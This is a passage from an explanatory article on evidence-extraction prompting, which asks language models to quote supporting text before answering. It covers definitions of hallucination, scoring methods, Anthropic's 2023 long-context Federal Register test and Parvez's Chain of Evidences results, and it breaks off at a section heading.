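# Evidence-extraction prompts: asking a language model to find support in a text before it answers

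## What an evidence-extraction prompt is and how it is supposed to work

An evidence-extraction prompt is an instruction to a language model to find the passages in a supplied text that bear on a question, and to answer from those passages. The supplied text, or context, may be a contract, a set of research papers or the results of a web search. Language models write fluent answers even when the context doesn't contain the answer, and readers often can't tell when this has happened without checking the text. Requiring the model to produce its evidence is meant to make it invent less. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, recommends the technique for long documents.

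### A lease with a missing clause

Take a short invented lease, with its sentences numbered.

> 1. The tenancy runs for twelve months from 1 March.
> 2. The tenant pays £900 rent on the first day of each month.
> 3. The tenant pays a deposit of £900 before moving in.
> 4. The landlord returns the deposit within 30 days of the end of the tenancy, less the cost of any damage.
> 5. Either side may end the tenancy early by giving two months' notice in writing.
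> 6. The tenant may keep one cat.
> 7. The landlord repairs the boiler and the roof.

The tenant wants to know whether subletting the spare room is allowed, but none of the seven sentences is relevant to that question. A model given only the lease and the question may well reply that clause 8 requires the tenant to get the landlord's written consent. There is no clause 8. The model's training data contained many leases with a clause like that, which makes the invented sentence a very likely continuation.

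A revised prompt asks the model to copy out, word for word, the sentences of the lease that bear on the question, or to write "No relevant quotes" if there are none, and then to answer from the quotes alone. (The wording follows Anthropic's *cite your sources*, a ready-made prompt for questioning a company's annual report.) If this works, the model replies "No relevant quotes" and adds that the lease has no term on subletting. The tenant wanted more than that, but the reply is correct, and a tenant who reads it knows to ask the landlord or look up the law, whereas one who read the made-up clause would have stopped looking.

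An evidence-extraction prompt requires the model to write down its evidence, so a stern warning alone does not count as one. The strict prompt in *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) includes the words "Don't make it up" and tells the model to review the story for relevant information, but it asks only for the final answers.

### What counts as an error

The usual word for clause 8 is "hallucination", which has caused a good deal of confusion. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used it for any part of a summary that the source document does not support. They distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material that the source does not contain. Their example is a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's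 summary described Sadiq Khan, whom the article names as the likely main rival, as a former mayor, which is intrinsic. Another renamed the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic. A third added that the election was in 2016, which is also extrinsic because the article never gives the year. Since the year is correct, Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination.

An answer can contradict the context or add to it. It can also be false in the world, independently of either. In the lease example, "the landlord has 14 days to return the deposit" contradicts sentence 4, and the mention of clause 8 is an addition. A remark that the landlord must fit a smoke alarm is also an addition, even where the law requires one.

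Later papers use the terms differently. *HalluLens* (2025) keeps "extrinsic" but measures it against the model's training data. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) classes even a true answer as an intrinsic hallucination if it departs from the input, as when the context says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998. Anthropic's guide covers both text that is factually incorrect and text that is inconsistent with the context. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that every definition depends on a choice, often unstated, about which source counts as the truth and which takes precedence in a conflict. In their example, a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarization might mark that reply as a hallucination, while a researcher on general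 question answering might not. A headline such as "hallucinations down 40%" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

For prompts that work on a supplied text, the narrower term "unsupported claim" is more useful, which means a statement in the answer that the context does not support, whether or not it is true. The statement may contradict the context or add something to it. Groundedness is the degree to which the context supports the claims in an answer. The context can support a claim without using the same words. To test for support, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, ask whether an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. For example, the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out passes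 the test if the source gives his birth date and the album's release date, even if it never mentions his age.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the test and treat the quality of the source as a separate matter, so a grounded answer can still be false. Suppose the lease gives the landlord 30 days to return a deposit, but local law allows only 14. "The landlord has 30 days" is then grounded in the lease but wrong about what the landlord owes. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) uses more extreme cases, in which the context presents fabricated evidence for claims such as wood being magnetic and the faithful answer is therefore false.

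The two standards also need different checks. Following earlier work, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) says that judging factuality requires an outside authority, whereas hallucination can be judged by comparing the response with the evidence the model was supposed to use. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes accuracy relative to a given context from accuracy relative to the world. Its successor, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), adds that practical jobs such as analysing a financial report usually need both. An evidence-extraction prompt can help directly only with accuracy relative to the context, because a model that quotes an out-of-date lease correctly will still reproduce out-of-date terms.

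### The forms of the prompt

The subletting prompt above is an example of quote-then-answer prompting. In a single call, the model writes the quotes and then the answer, with the whole context still in view. The prompt tells the model to use only the quotes, but nothing enforces this, so the model can still draw on a sentence it did not copy out, or on no sentence at all.

Answer-from-extracts uses two calls to make the model rely on the extracts. The first call extracts the evidence, and the second gets the question and the extracts but not the full context. Anything the first call misses is therefore unavailable to the second. If someone asks when the landlord must return the deposit after notice on 1 June, and the first call returns only sentence 4, the second call includes the 30-day period but not the information needed to work out when it starts.

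A model can also mark the facts in place. It repeats the supplied text with tags around the relevant facts, then puts matching tags in the answer so that a reader can connect the answer to the text.

Citing lines by number takes less output than quoting them. Software numbers the lines of the context, and the model returns the numbers of the lines it relied on. For example, the prompt in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) asks for the answer and its supporting lines, or "NA". The model cannot misquote the evidence this way, though it can cite the wrong line.

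In the last form, the search comes after the answer. The model drafts an answer freely, looks for a quote to support each claim, and deletes any claim for which it finds none. Some systems instead use a separate program to pick the passage most similar to each claim. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) cautions that the most similar passage does not necessarily support the claim. In the lease, for example, sentence 4 is the most similar to the claim "The landlord returns the deposit within 14 days," but it refutes that claim.

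The literature often discusses evidence extraction alongside chain-of-thought prompting and models' built-in reasoning. Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning steps before the answer. Those steps can draw on anything, including what the model learned in training, whereas an evidence-extraction prompt asks for material from the context. Some prompts combine the two. Newer models often generate their own reasoning before they reply, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.4*, recommends asking for an outline of the steps when that reasoning is switched off. Built-in reasoning complicates comparisons between extraction prompts and direct answers, because the model may already have found the right passage before it writes a "direct" answer, so the extraction step may add less.

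Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a search step before the model answers. Typically, software splits a collection of documents into chunks, ranks them by similarity to the question and gives the model the top-ranked ones as context. An evidence-extraction prompt works only on the chunks the search returns, so no wording of the prompt can recover a passage the search missed. Banerjee and colleagues point out that similarity ranking cannot determine in advance which combination of passages a question will need. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the model still generates its answer word by word from probabilities, so even a good search does not guarantee that the answer matches what was found.

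### Why it might work

There are several explanations for why asking for evidence should help, and they make different predictions. The cleanest way to test any of them is the design used in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which varies only the instruction and keeps the model, the input and the output format the same. This isolates the effect of the prompt, but identifying the mechanism that produced the effect requires further controls.

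The most obvious explanation for why extraction may help is that a model that must produce a quote has to find the relevant passage, when it might otherwise answer from a general impression of the document. Anthropic's *long context tips* gives this explanation when it describes quoting as a way to cut through the "noise" of a long text. If finding the passage is what matters, the benefit should be large when two relevant sentences sit in a hundred pages and disappear when the experimenter supplies only those two sentences.

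Quoting may also help by putting the evidence near the answer, which is slightly different from helping the model locate it. A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each based on all the text before it, including the model's own output. A quote at the top of the reply is right next to the answer, while the original passage may be forty pages earlier. Banerjee and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did worse when the needed information was in the middle of a long input, which gives some reason to suspect that nearness matters. To test nearness separately from location, software can paste the correct passage beside the question, so the model doesn't have to search for it. If that helps as much as quoting does, nearness may be enough. Asking for the answer before the quote should also remove the benefit if nearness is the cause.

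Extraction may also help by giving the model less text to reason over. This can apply only to answer-from-extracts, because quote-then-answer adds the quotes to the full context and so makes the text longer. One way to test this is to give the model the same extracts with and without the full context. Any gain from removing the context has to be weighed against the cases where the extracts were incomplete.

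Another hope is that extraction will keep the model from answering from memory. Clause 8 came from other people's leases, and a model that has just written down what this lease contains may be less likely to fill in from the others. Contexts like the magnetic wood are the natural test, because an answer from memory differs visibly from one based on the context. The standard prompt of Ming and colleagues already includes an instruction to use only the information in the context, but no request for quotes. The test has to compare that prompt with and without an extraction step to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the quotes. It is also quite possible for a model to copy a sentence perfectly and still answer from memory.

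The fifth explanation is that an empty extract may make the model more likely to refuse when the text has no answer. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a common way of training models to reason encourages guessing, because a lucky guess earns a reward and an honest refusal often earns a penalty. But once the model has written "No relevant quotes", a made-up lease clause would contradict that line, while "the lease has no term on this" follows naturally. Anthropic's *Long context window tips* includes an explicit rule to answer only if there are relevant quotes.

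Testing an evidence-extraction prompt requires some questions that can be answered from the given text alone and some that can't. For example, Ming and colleagues pair a passage containing figures on Dallas commuters in 2015 with a question about 2009. The 2009 figures may well exist elsewhere, but they aren't in the passage. Gui and colleagues sort the results into correct responses (including correct refusals), refusals of answerable questions, and hallucinations. All three have to be counted, because a prompt that only makes a model refuse more often will also reduce hallucinations. A fair control is a prompt that allows the model to answer "not in the text" but doesn't ask it to extract evidence.

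The remaining explanation is that the evidence helps the reader. A tenant who sees sentence 4 next to the answer can check it in a few seconds, which would be useful even if the answers themselves were no better. Testing this requires an experiment that measures how accurately and quickly people judge right and wrong answers with and without the evidence. The benefit also depends on the quote being real and the reader looking at it. Signé and colleagues observe that a quote produced on request is freely generated text, so it may not occur in the source. A citation is itself a claim that the model generated, as *LMLineage* (2026) remarks, and even a genuine quote may lack explanation faithfulness, meaning that the answer did not depend on it.

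### How to measure it

A multi-hop question is one whose answer needs two or more separate facts from the context. In the deposit example, one such question is when the landlord must return the money by if the tenant gives written notice on 1 June. Under sentence 5, the tenancy ends on 1 August, and under sentence 4, the landlord has 30 days from then, so the answer is 31 August.

Suppose the model extracts sentences 1, 3 and 4 and answers "31 August". Answer accuracy is 1. Evidence recall, the share of the needed evidence that the model extracted, is 1/2, because sentence 5 is missing. Evidence precision, the share of the extracted text that was needed, is 1/3. Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) in an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.4 here.

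How did the model get the date right without sentence 5? It may have used the sentence and failed to list it. It may also have assumed two months because two months is a common notice period. A mark for the answer alone cannot separate these, and this is the argument for a joint score that requires both a right answer and right evidence. Banerjee and colleagues report all three: answer, evidence and both together. With ten questions the results might look like this:

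| | Right evidence | Wrong or incomplete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 1 |

Answer accuracy is 0.8, evidence accuracy is 0.7 and the joint score is 0.6. The joint score cannot be calculated from the other two. If eight of ten answers and seven of ten sets of evidence are right, the number of questions with both right could be anything from five to seven.

Benchmarks differ in what they count as the right evidence, which matters for any prompt that encourages generous quoting. *HotpotQA* (2018), a dataset of multi-hop questions, gives its strict joint mark only when the answer and the set of supporting sentences both match exactly. According to *Revealing the Importance of Semantic Retrieval for Machine Reading at Scale* (2019), a system gets the point on the fact-checking benchmark FEVER if its verdict is right and the sentences it submits, at most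 five, include all the needed ones. A model that extracts sentences 3, 4 and 5 of the lease and gives the right date would pass the FEVER rule but fail the HotpotQA one, because the sentence about the size of the deposit isn't needed.

HotpotQA also has a joint score that gives partial credit. It multiplies answer precision by evidence precision, does the same for recall, and takes the F1 of the two products. Suppose the model writes "by 31 August" and the marking key has "31 August". Two of the model's three words match, so answer precision is 2/3 and answer recall is 1. With the incomplete evidence from before, joint precision is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, joint recall is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, and the joint F1 is about 0.31. Kim and colleagues use the same name for the answer F1 times the evidence F1, which gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. *XHotpotQA* (2026) warns against treating the two as equal. The difference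 is tiny here, but scores from different papers are strictly comparable only if they use the same formula.

Groundedness is the share of claims in the answer that the text supports, and the list of extracts is not counted. Suppose a longer reply makes four claims: the tenancy ends on 1 August, the deposit is £900, the landlord must return it by 31 August, and the money must be kept in a protected account until then. The lease supports all but the last, so groundedness is 0.75. Under the stricter rule of Jacovi and colleagues, a response fails if it contains even one ungrounded claim that carries information. This reply would fail because of the claim about the protected account, even if the law requires one.

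A measure like that encourages vague answers. "The lease has a rule about returning the deposit" is fully grounded but useless, so Jacovi and colleagues disqualify responses that do not properly address the request. Refusals make this problem worse. The subletting question has no evidence to find, so evidence recall is zero divided by zero, and it makes sense to score whether the model declined to answer. But a model that declines every question gets full marks there and never makes an unsupported claim about a clause. Only its wrongful refusals, where it reports that the context lacks an answer that is there, would count against it, and finding them requires also asking questions the lease does answer, such as the one about the deposit.

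## Anthropic's 2023 test of pulling quotes before answering

Anthropic ran an early test of quote-then-answer prompting in 2023, and its documentation still includes the resulting advice. Claude models could then take in 100,000 tokens at once, roughly 250 pages, and developers wanted to know how to get reliable answers from that much text. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) reports a test of two techniques. One was to have the model copy out relevant quotes before answering. The other was to put worked examples in the prompt, mainly questions about other parts of the same document with their correct answers.

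### How the test worked

The document was the 13 July 2023 issue of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices. Claude's training data ended before that date, so it was unlikely to include the issue's contents. *实验性测试 Claude 的长上下文问答能力*, a Chinese translation of the code notebook that Anthropic released with the post, shows that the team split the issue into separate notices and dropped the shortest and longest, which left 88. Two of these served as examples, with sample questions written by hand. Claude then wrote five multiple-choice questions on each of the other 86, or 430 in all, each with one right answer and three wrong ones.

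Using a model to write questions creates problems. Claude's right answers tended to be more detailed than its wrong ones, which made them easier to guess. Some questions referred to "this notice", which is ambiguous when the text contains a dozen notices. Others could be answered without the document, such as what the Department of Transportation does, or asked for a word count, which a model that reads tokens instead of words often gets wrong even on a short passage. To help prevent such problems, Anthropic's *Question/Answer Generation Prompt* asks for highly detailed wrong answers and for questions that name the notice they come from.

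Anthropic then ran two controls on Claude Instant 1.2, a smaller and faster model than its main one, Claude 2. Given only the notice that a question came from, the model answered 387 of the 430 questions correctly, or 90%. The team dropped the other 43, because a question that is too hard with a short text is no use for testing a long one. Given an unrelated notice, the model would have scored 25% by guessing. The post reports 34% and the notebook has 155 out of 430, or 36%, probably because the figures come from different runs. Either way, general knowledge or hints in the wording gave some answers away, so a model that finds nothing in the long document should still get about a third of the questions right.

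Some answers in the key were also wrong. Anthropic noticed these errors among the questions the model had missed, many of which involved counting, so throwing out the questions with wrong answers removed only cases where the model and the key disagreed.

For each remaining question, the code built a long document by joining the right notice to randomly chosen others until the document reached about 70,000 or 95,000 tokens. Anthropic calls this a "randomized collage". The right notice went at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. When it goes at the beginning, the code mistakenly inserts it twice in a row. If the published scores came from the same code, those questions were a little easier than intended, whether or not the model pulled quotes first.

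Anthropic tested four prompts. The plain one only asked for the answer. The second added two general-knowledge examples, on the first US president and the boiling point of water. The third and fourth added two and five examples, respectively, about other notices in the same collage. Each prompt came with and without a "scratchpad", a marked space for evidence, and the scratchpad versions told the model to "Pull 2-3 relevant quotes from the record" before choosing. With three positions and two lengths, that makes 48 combinations for Claude Instant. Claude 2 already did so well at the task that a better prompt could help little, so Anthropic shows its results only for the plain prompt and the one that had worked best on Claude Instant.

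### What quoting changed

Asking for quotes improved accuracy in every direct comparison but slightly increased waiting time. Examples from the same document also helped, and five helped more than two. The general-knowledge examples did not seem to help. Anthropic recommended using many examples and the scratchpad together.

The post doesn't state in numbers how much the quotes helped by themselves. It shows the scores for each condition only in a chart, and concludes that the scratchpad always helps without saying by how much. The notebook doesn't provide the numbers either, because the cells that run the long documents have no printed results, and a comment in the code refers readers back to the post.

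The text of the post gives two accuracy figures for Claude 2: 0.939 with the plain prompt and 0.961 with the best one. The share of wrong answers therefore fell from 0.061 to 0.039, which is the 36% reduction in errors that Anthropic reports. On a set of 387 questions, that would mean about 15 mistakes instead of 24, a useful improvement for anyone who runs thousands of questions. But the better prompt contained both quotes and worked examples, so we can't tell from these figures how much the quotes contributed, and the examples might account for all of the improvement.

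Accuracy improved for answers in the beginning and middle of the document, but it could fall for answers near the end when the prompt included quotes and examples. Anthropic suggests that the examples are responsible, because they come between the document and the question and so put the end of the document further from where the model answers. That explanation must be roughly right if quotes helped at each position separately, but if each "head-to-head comparison" was an average over the three positions, the quotes may also have lowered accuracy near the end. Anthropic considers the loss minor, since only a small part of any long document is at its very end.

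Claude 2 did slightly worse when the right notice was in the middle of the longer collages. Claude Instant did worse the further the notice was from the question, so quoting could help it least when the notice was at the end. That holds whether quotes help by bringing the evidence nearer or by making the model look for it, and the experiment had no condition that separates these two explanations.

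One of the comparisons varies more than the request for quotes. In its plain version, Anthropic supplied the start of the model's reply, ending in "the correct answer to the question is:", so the model had to answer immediately. The scratchpad version had no such opening. The pairs with two or five document examples are fairer, because neither version has the opening and the wording differs only in the request for quotes. Even in those pairs, the scratchpad ensures that the model writes something before it answers. A version that asked for a few sentences of reasoning and no quotes would have shown whether quotes in particular matter.

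### Limits of a multiple-choice test

The scoring code checked only the letter of the chosen answer. A reply with the right letter got full marks even if it invented a quote or quoted the wrong notice, so evidence recall and evidence precision are unknown. The test did not count unsupported claims either. A model choosing among four options has no opportunity to make up a clause 8, the sort of error people now use these prompts to prevent.

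The test also didn't measure whether the model declines to answer when the text lacks the answer. Every collage contained the answer, and the questions had no "not in the record" option. The control with the unrelated notice came close to testing this, but it used the plain prompt and forced a choice. Repeating it with the scratchpad and that fifth option would have shown whether the model declines when it can't find supporting quotes.

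A few months later, Anthropic reported a case in which refusals do seem to have mattered. Claude 2.1 had to answer a question from one sentence buried in a very long text. According to Willison (2023), in *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*, beginning the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:" raised its score from 27% to 98%. The Decoder, a technology news site, explains that the model seemed reluctant to answer from a single sentence, especially one that looked out of place. If so, Claude 2.1 may often have found the sentence but wrongly refused to answer from it, and the opening words worked by preventing those refusals. The gain is much larger than Claude 2's, but it comes from an artificial task and one model with an unusual weakness. Developers also can't use this method on recent models, because Claude models from the 4.6 generation onwards return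 an error if a request supplies the start of the reply (Anthropic, *Prompting best practices*).

An example in Anthropic's prompting tutorial has the opposite aim of stopping the model from answering when it shouldn't. Claude is asked how many subscribers the company Matterport had on 31 May 2020. In a passage that Willison reproduces, Anthropic explains that when Claude is told to extract quotes first, it correctly notices that the quote does not answer the question. The tenant in the lease example needed this behaviour. This is a single demonstration, with no count of how often the method works.

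### What developers advise now

Anthropic's guide to reducing hallucinations, as it stood in November 2026, recommends extracting word-for-word quotes first when a document is longer than 20,000 tokens, or about 50 pages. The sample prompt asks for a review of a company's privacy policy under European and Californian law. The model must copy out the most relevant passages, or write "No relevant quotes found." if there are none. It must then analyse the policy using only those quotes, which it refers to by number. Anthropic also suggests having the model check its finished draft and retract any claim for which it finds no supporting quote. *Prompting best practices*, which covers all the current Claude models, repeats the advice to quote first, with patient records as its example.

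Neither guide cites any measurement of quoting first. The 2023 experiment supports the current advice only indirectly, because the prompt has changed. In 2023 the model had to find two or three quotes, could not report that there were none, and was free to use anything else in the document. The test therefore lacked the two instructions that now look most useful against invented answers, which allow the model to say it found nothing and restrict it to the extracts. The long documents Anthropic tested were also all much longer than 20,000 tokens.

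The models have also changed since 2023. On the newest ones, including Claude Fable 5.2, built-in reasoning is always on, and at high effort settings Fable 5.2 reasons before almost every reply. The plain condition of the 2023 test, in which the model had to answer immediately, has no real equivalent on these models, so the gains may not carry over. Anthropic advises developers to treat any technique described for a specific model as measured on that model, and to retest it before using it on another.

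Willison (2024), in *Long context prompting tips*, reproduces a line from Anthropic's older documentation saying that putting the question after the documents can improve response quality by up to 30% in tests. This figure is not evidence for quoting, which Anthropic recommends separately without giving a figure. A copy of Anthropic's tips from October 2025 still had the 30%, but the current page says only that the order improves performance. The 2023 post also measured how well worked examples from the same text helped the model answer multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's guidance for the Claude 3 models referred readers to that post, but recommended the examples for *writing* such questions.

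OpenAI's advice has moved away from prescribing steps like these. Its *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (2025) came fairly close to quote-then-answer. For inputs above about 10,000 tokens, it recommended that the model first make a short internal outline of the relevant sections, restate the user's constraints, and tie each claim in the answer to a named section. The model was also to quote or paraphrase any date, threshold or clause the answer depended on. OpenAI wrote that this improves recall and that the guide draws on internal testing and customer feedback, but gave no figures. Software can't check an internal outline against the source as it can a quote.

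OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that detailed procedures left over from older prompts can add noise and narrow the model's search for a solution. OpenAI prefers that developers describe the result they want. For answers based on evidence, this means specifying which claims need support, how much is enough, and what to do when it is missing. The guide adds that a lack of evidence shouldn't automatically become a factual "no". This matters for the lease, because a lease doesn't forbid subletting just by not mentioning it. Neither OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* nor its *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its newest models, has a section on long documents or on quoting first.

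OpenAI has a separate guide to citations. A developer labels each block of the supplied text, and the model puts the label of the supporting block after the sentence it supports. OpenAI recommends citing whole blocks by default because line ranges, though more precise, are harder for the model. The instructions forbid inventing labels and citing outside knowledge. Readers can check the cited blocks, but this method doesn't make the model collect its evidence before it begins to answer.

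In a January 2026 version of its guide to Gemini 3, Google warns that the model may fall back on its training data when the supplied context contradicts it, for example by stating that crabs are fictional and have never existed. Google recommends telling the model explicitly that the supplied context is the only source of truth for the session. Like Anthropic's instruction to "only base your analysis on the extracted quotes", this limits what the model may rely on, but it allows the model to use the whole context and does not require it to show which part it used.

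## Chain of Evidences and Evidence to Generate: asking for reasoning drawn from the context

Anthropic's 2023 test did not settle whether the quotes themselves helped or whether the model did better simply because it wrote something before choosing an answer. Comparing an evidence-extraction prompt with chain-of-thought prompting tests this more directly, because the model writes out its reasoning in both cases. *Chain of Evidences and Evidence to Generate* (Parvez, 2024) made this comparison on eight sets of questions, using GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's PaLM-2. Those models and their scores are long out of date, but the failures are still useful because they show in detail how a model can attend closely to a text and get the answer wrong.

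### One call or two

Parvez objects that "think step by step" doesn't specify where the steps should come from. Chain of Evidences, the simpler of the two methods, is meant to fix this in a single call. The prompt first gives the model its task, such as judging a claim from a context, and then the main instruction, "Generate the answer with evidence and explanation." A longer version puts "Think step-by-step" before that instruction. The prompt ends with a list of the permitted answers, if there are only a few, and an instruction to return two labelled fields, one for the answer and one for the evidence and explanation.

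This wording doesn't ask for a quotation. If asked when the landlord must return the deposit, a model could give as its evidence that notice is two months and the landlord then has 30 days, which combines two sentences of the lease without copying either. Such evidence is short and easy to reason from, but software can't search for it in the source, and a paraphrase can add things the context doesn't contain. For example, one claim in the fact-checking set FEVER was that there is no computer game called Firefox. The model wrote as its evidence that the context states that Firefox is a web browser, "not a computer game". The chain-of-thought reply to the same question also mentions the browser, but adds that the context has nothing about a game. The words "not a computer game" therefore look like the model's own inference, although its verdict was right.

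Evidence to Generate uses the same prompt twice. The first call gets the full context and returns an answer with its evidence. Software then passes the evidence as the context to a second call, which returns the final answer. This is a kind of answer-from-extracts, except that the extracts may be paraphrased and the first call has already tried to answer the question. The evidence can also contain the answer. For a question about which empire conquered southeastern Britain, the evidence ended with "so the answer is Roman", which the second call could simply copy.

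Parvez recommends one call for contexts under about 200 tokens and two calls for longer ones. If a question has several parts, the second call should also include the original context, because the evidence may cover only some of them. The second call's input is usually short, so Evidence to Generate averaged about 1.5 seconds, compared with 1 second for chain-of-thought prompting.

Parvez also tried dividing the work among three ChatGPT agents. One worked out what the pronouns referred to, another ranked the sentences by relevance, and a third answered. On HotpotQA, the set of multi-hop questions, this setup scored 10 points lower than Evidence to Generate. The ranking agent had no information about how the answering agent would combine the sentences, so for a question about two people it could rank every sentence about one above every sentence about the other. A model that answers the whole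 question while collecting evidence is more likely to include evidence about both people.

### Scores against chain-of-thought prompting

The main results below come from Parvez. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the answer key. The LogiQA scores are for the longer version of Chain of Evidences, and the other scores are for Evidence to Generate.

| Question set and measure | Model | Questions | Chain-of-thought | Parvez's prompt |
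|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact match | ChatGPT | about 7,400 | 43.4 | 47.1 |
| HotpotQA, exact match | PaLM-2 | about 1,500 | 44.5 | 46.8 |
| FEVER, accuracy | ChatGPT | about 10,100 | 76.7 | 80.7 |
| FEVER, accuracy | PaLM-2 | about 1,000 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| ELI5, F1 | ChatGPT | 300 | 27.0 | 25.1 |
| ELI5, F1 | PaLM-2 | 300 | 15.3 | 17.4 |
| LogiQA, accuracy | GPT-4 | 651 | 38.6 | 53.8 |
| LogiQA, accuracy | PaLM-2 | 651 | 35.0 | 36.4 |

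The ChatGPT results on HotpotQA and FEVER are the most reliable because the samples are large. Evidence to Generate produced roughly 270 more correct answers on HotpotQA and 400 more correct verdicts on FEVER than chain-of-thought prompting. HotpotQA is also a fair test of finding evidence, since each question comes with two relevant documents and eight irrelevant ones. But Evidence to Generate makes two calls to the model instead of one, so some of the gain may come from the second try. Systems trained for these tasks still scored much higher, at 72.7 on HotpotQA and 94.2 on FEVER.

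The reported PaLM-2 gain on HotpotQA fell from 17 points in an earlier version of the paper to a little over two in the revised version, which Parvez posted in March 2025.

ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five") asks for long answers to open-ended questions. ChatGPT's F1 score on it fell from 27.0 to 25.1. Parvez attributes the drop to answer length, since the task called for about 130 words and the evidence prompt produced fewer than 100. A short answer loses F1 marks for what it leaves out, even if everything in it is supported, so the drop does not necessarily mean the answers were less grounded. PaLM-2's score on the same questions rose.

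### The LogiQA result

LogiQA contains multiple-choice logic questions from China's civil service examination. The 15-point gain with GPT-4 is the largest in the paper. In the abstract, Parvez gives the lead over chain-of-thought prompting as 18%, but the scores in the table, 38.6 and 53.8, are 15.2 points apart. The abstract's other two leads on LogiQA, 11% and 9% over more elaborate reasoning methods, match the differences in the table.

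The bigger problem is that the 38.6 comes from a different set of questions. Parvez took it from *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which had taken it from someone else's experiment. The same figure, 38.55 before rounding, appears in *DetermLR* (2023) as GPT-4's score on 179 questions that the researchers picked by hand from the LogiQA test set. Parvez used 651 questions. The 179 may well be harder, since two volunteers scored 73% and 59% on them, while the usual figure for people on LogiQA as a whole is 86%. Parvez's policy was to use published chain-of-thought scores where they were higher than the paper's own reruns. This is meant to favour the baseline, but it works only if both scores come from the same questions.

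Other researchers got much higher scores from GPT-4 without asking for evidence. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) reports 57.8% on 651 English LogiQA questions with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, a higher score than Chain of Evidences achieved. In *Logic-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4 scored 59.0% with chain-of-thought prompting and 59.2% without it, on 1,302 questions in Chinese and English. These comparisons aren't exact, because the versions of GPT-4 may differ and the questions may too. LogiQA has 651 development questions and another 651 test questions, according to *Evaluation of OpenAI o1* (2024), so two studies with 651 questions may have used different sets. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a 19-point gap between two chain-of-thought baselines.

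Comparisons within a single study give smaller gains, which make an improvement of a few points on logic questions believable, but not one of 15. With PaLM-2, Chain of Evidences got about nine more of the 651 questions right. With Gemini Pro, on a random sample of 100 questions, it scored 41 against 35. *Logic-of-Thought* tests a related method, in which the model selects the sentences that state conditions, a program derives what follows from them, and the results go into the prompt alongside the full text. On LogiQA this raised GPT-4's score for direct answers by 0.9 points but lowered its chain-of-thought score by 0.6, mainly because of extraction mistakes.

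In the LogiQA replies that Parvez prints, the answer field also comes before the reasoning. If the model wrote them in that order, the evidence can't have influenced the answer. In one question, a producer is recording seven albums, F must come second, and there are four possible orders to choose from. Chain of Evidences chose the right one, but in its first step it rejected another order for not having F second, although F was second. It also never rejected the order that begins with F. A joint score would count this as a failure.

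### When the context is right, and when it is not enough

One of the HotpotQA questions is whether Dafeng District and Dazhou are in the same province. Dafeng is in Jiangsu and Dazhou is in Sichuan, so the correct answer is no. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model placed both in Sichuan. It noticed that the context put them in different provinces, but called this "false information" and answered yes. Evidence-extraction prompts are meant to prevent this kind of answering from memory. With Evidence to Generate, the model wrote down the two provinces and answered no.

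The opposite failure occurred on a question about who has the most trophies in the Premier League. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model correctly answered Manchester United, after writing that the club had won more trophies than any other in English football. This required knowing that Manchester United plays in the Premier League. With Evidence to Generate, the model wrote that Alan Shearer holds the record for most Premier League goals, with 260, and answered "Alan Shearer", a player, even though the question was about trophies won by clubs.

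Parvez blames too much emphasis on grounding, which can stop a model from using common knowledge. The wording probably contributed as well, since the sentence about Shearer contains both "most" and "Premier League" and so superficially matches the question better than a sentence about English football. Checking that the evidence is in the source would not catch this kind of error, because the problem is the link between the evidence and the question.

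A FEVER example shows common knowledge failing in another way. The claim was that Brian De Palma, the film director, is a writer, and the correct verdict was that the source supports it. The model gave as its evidence that the context does not mention this, and answered "REFUTES". The prompt allowed only two verdicts, so the model could not report that it had found nothing, and it treated the lack of evidence as grounds for refuting the claim. When the format allowed replies such as "unknown", Parvez's prompts produced them more often than chain-of-thought prompting did, sometimes when the answer was available.

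Asking for evidence can also produce invented evidence. Another HotpotQA question is about an Australian city, founded in 1838, with a boarding school that a prime minister opened and that shares its name with a school in London. The answer key gives Marion, South Australia. Evidence to Generate answered Melbourne, and its evidence was that James Scullin opened Melbourne Grammar School in 1930 and that the school was named after Westminster School. Those two schools don't share a name. The second call received only this evidence, so it had no other text to correct it against.

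### Right reasoning with a wrong answer

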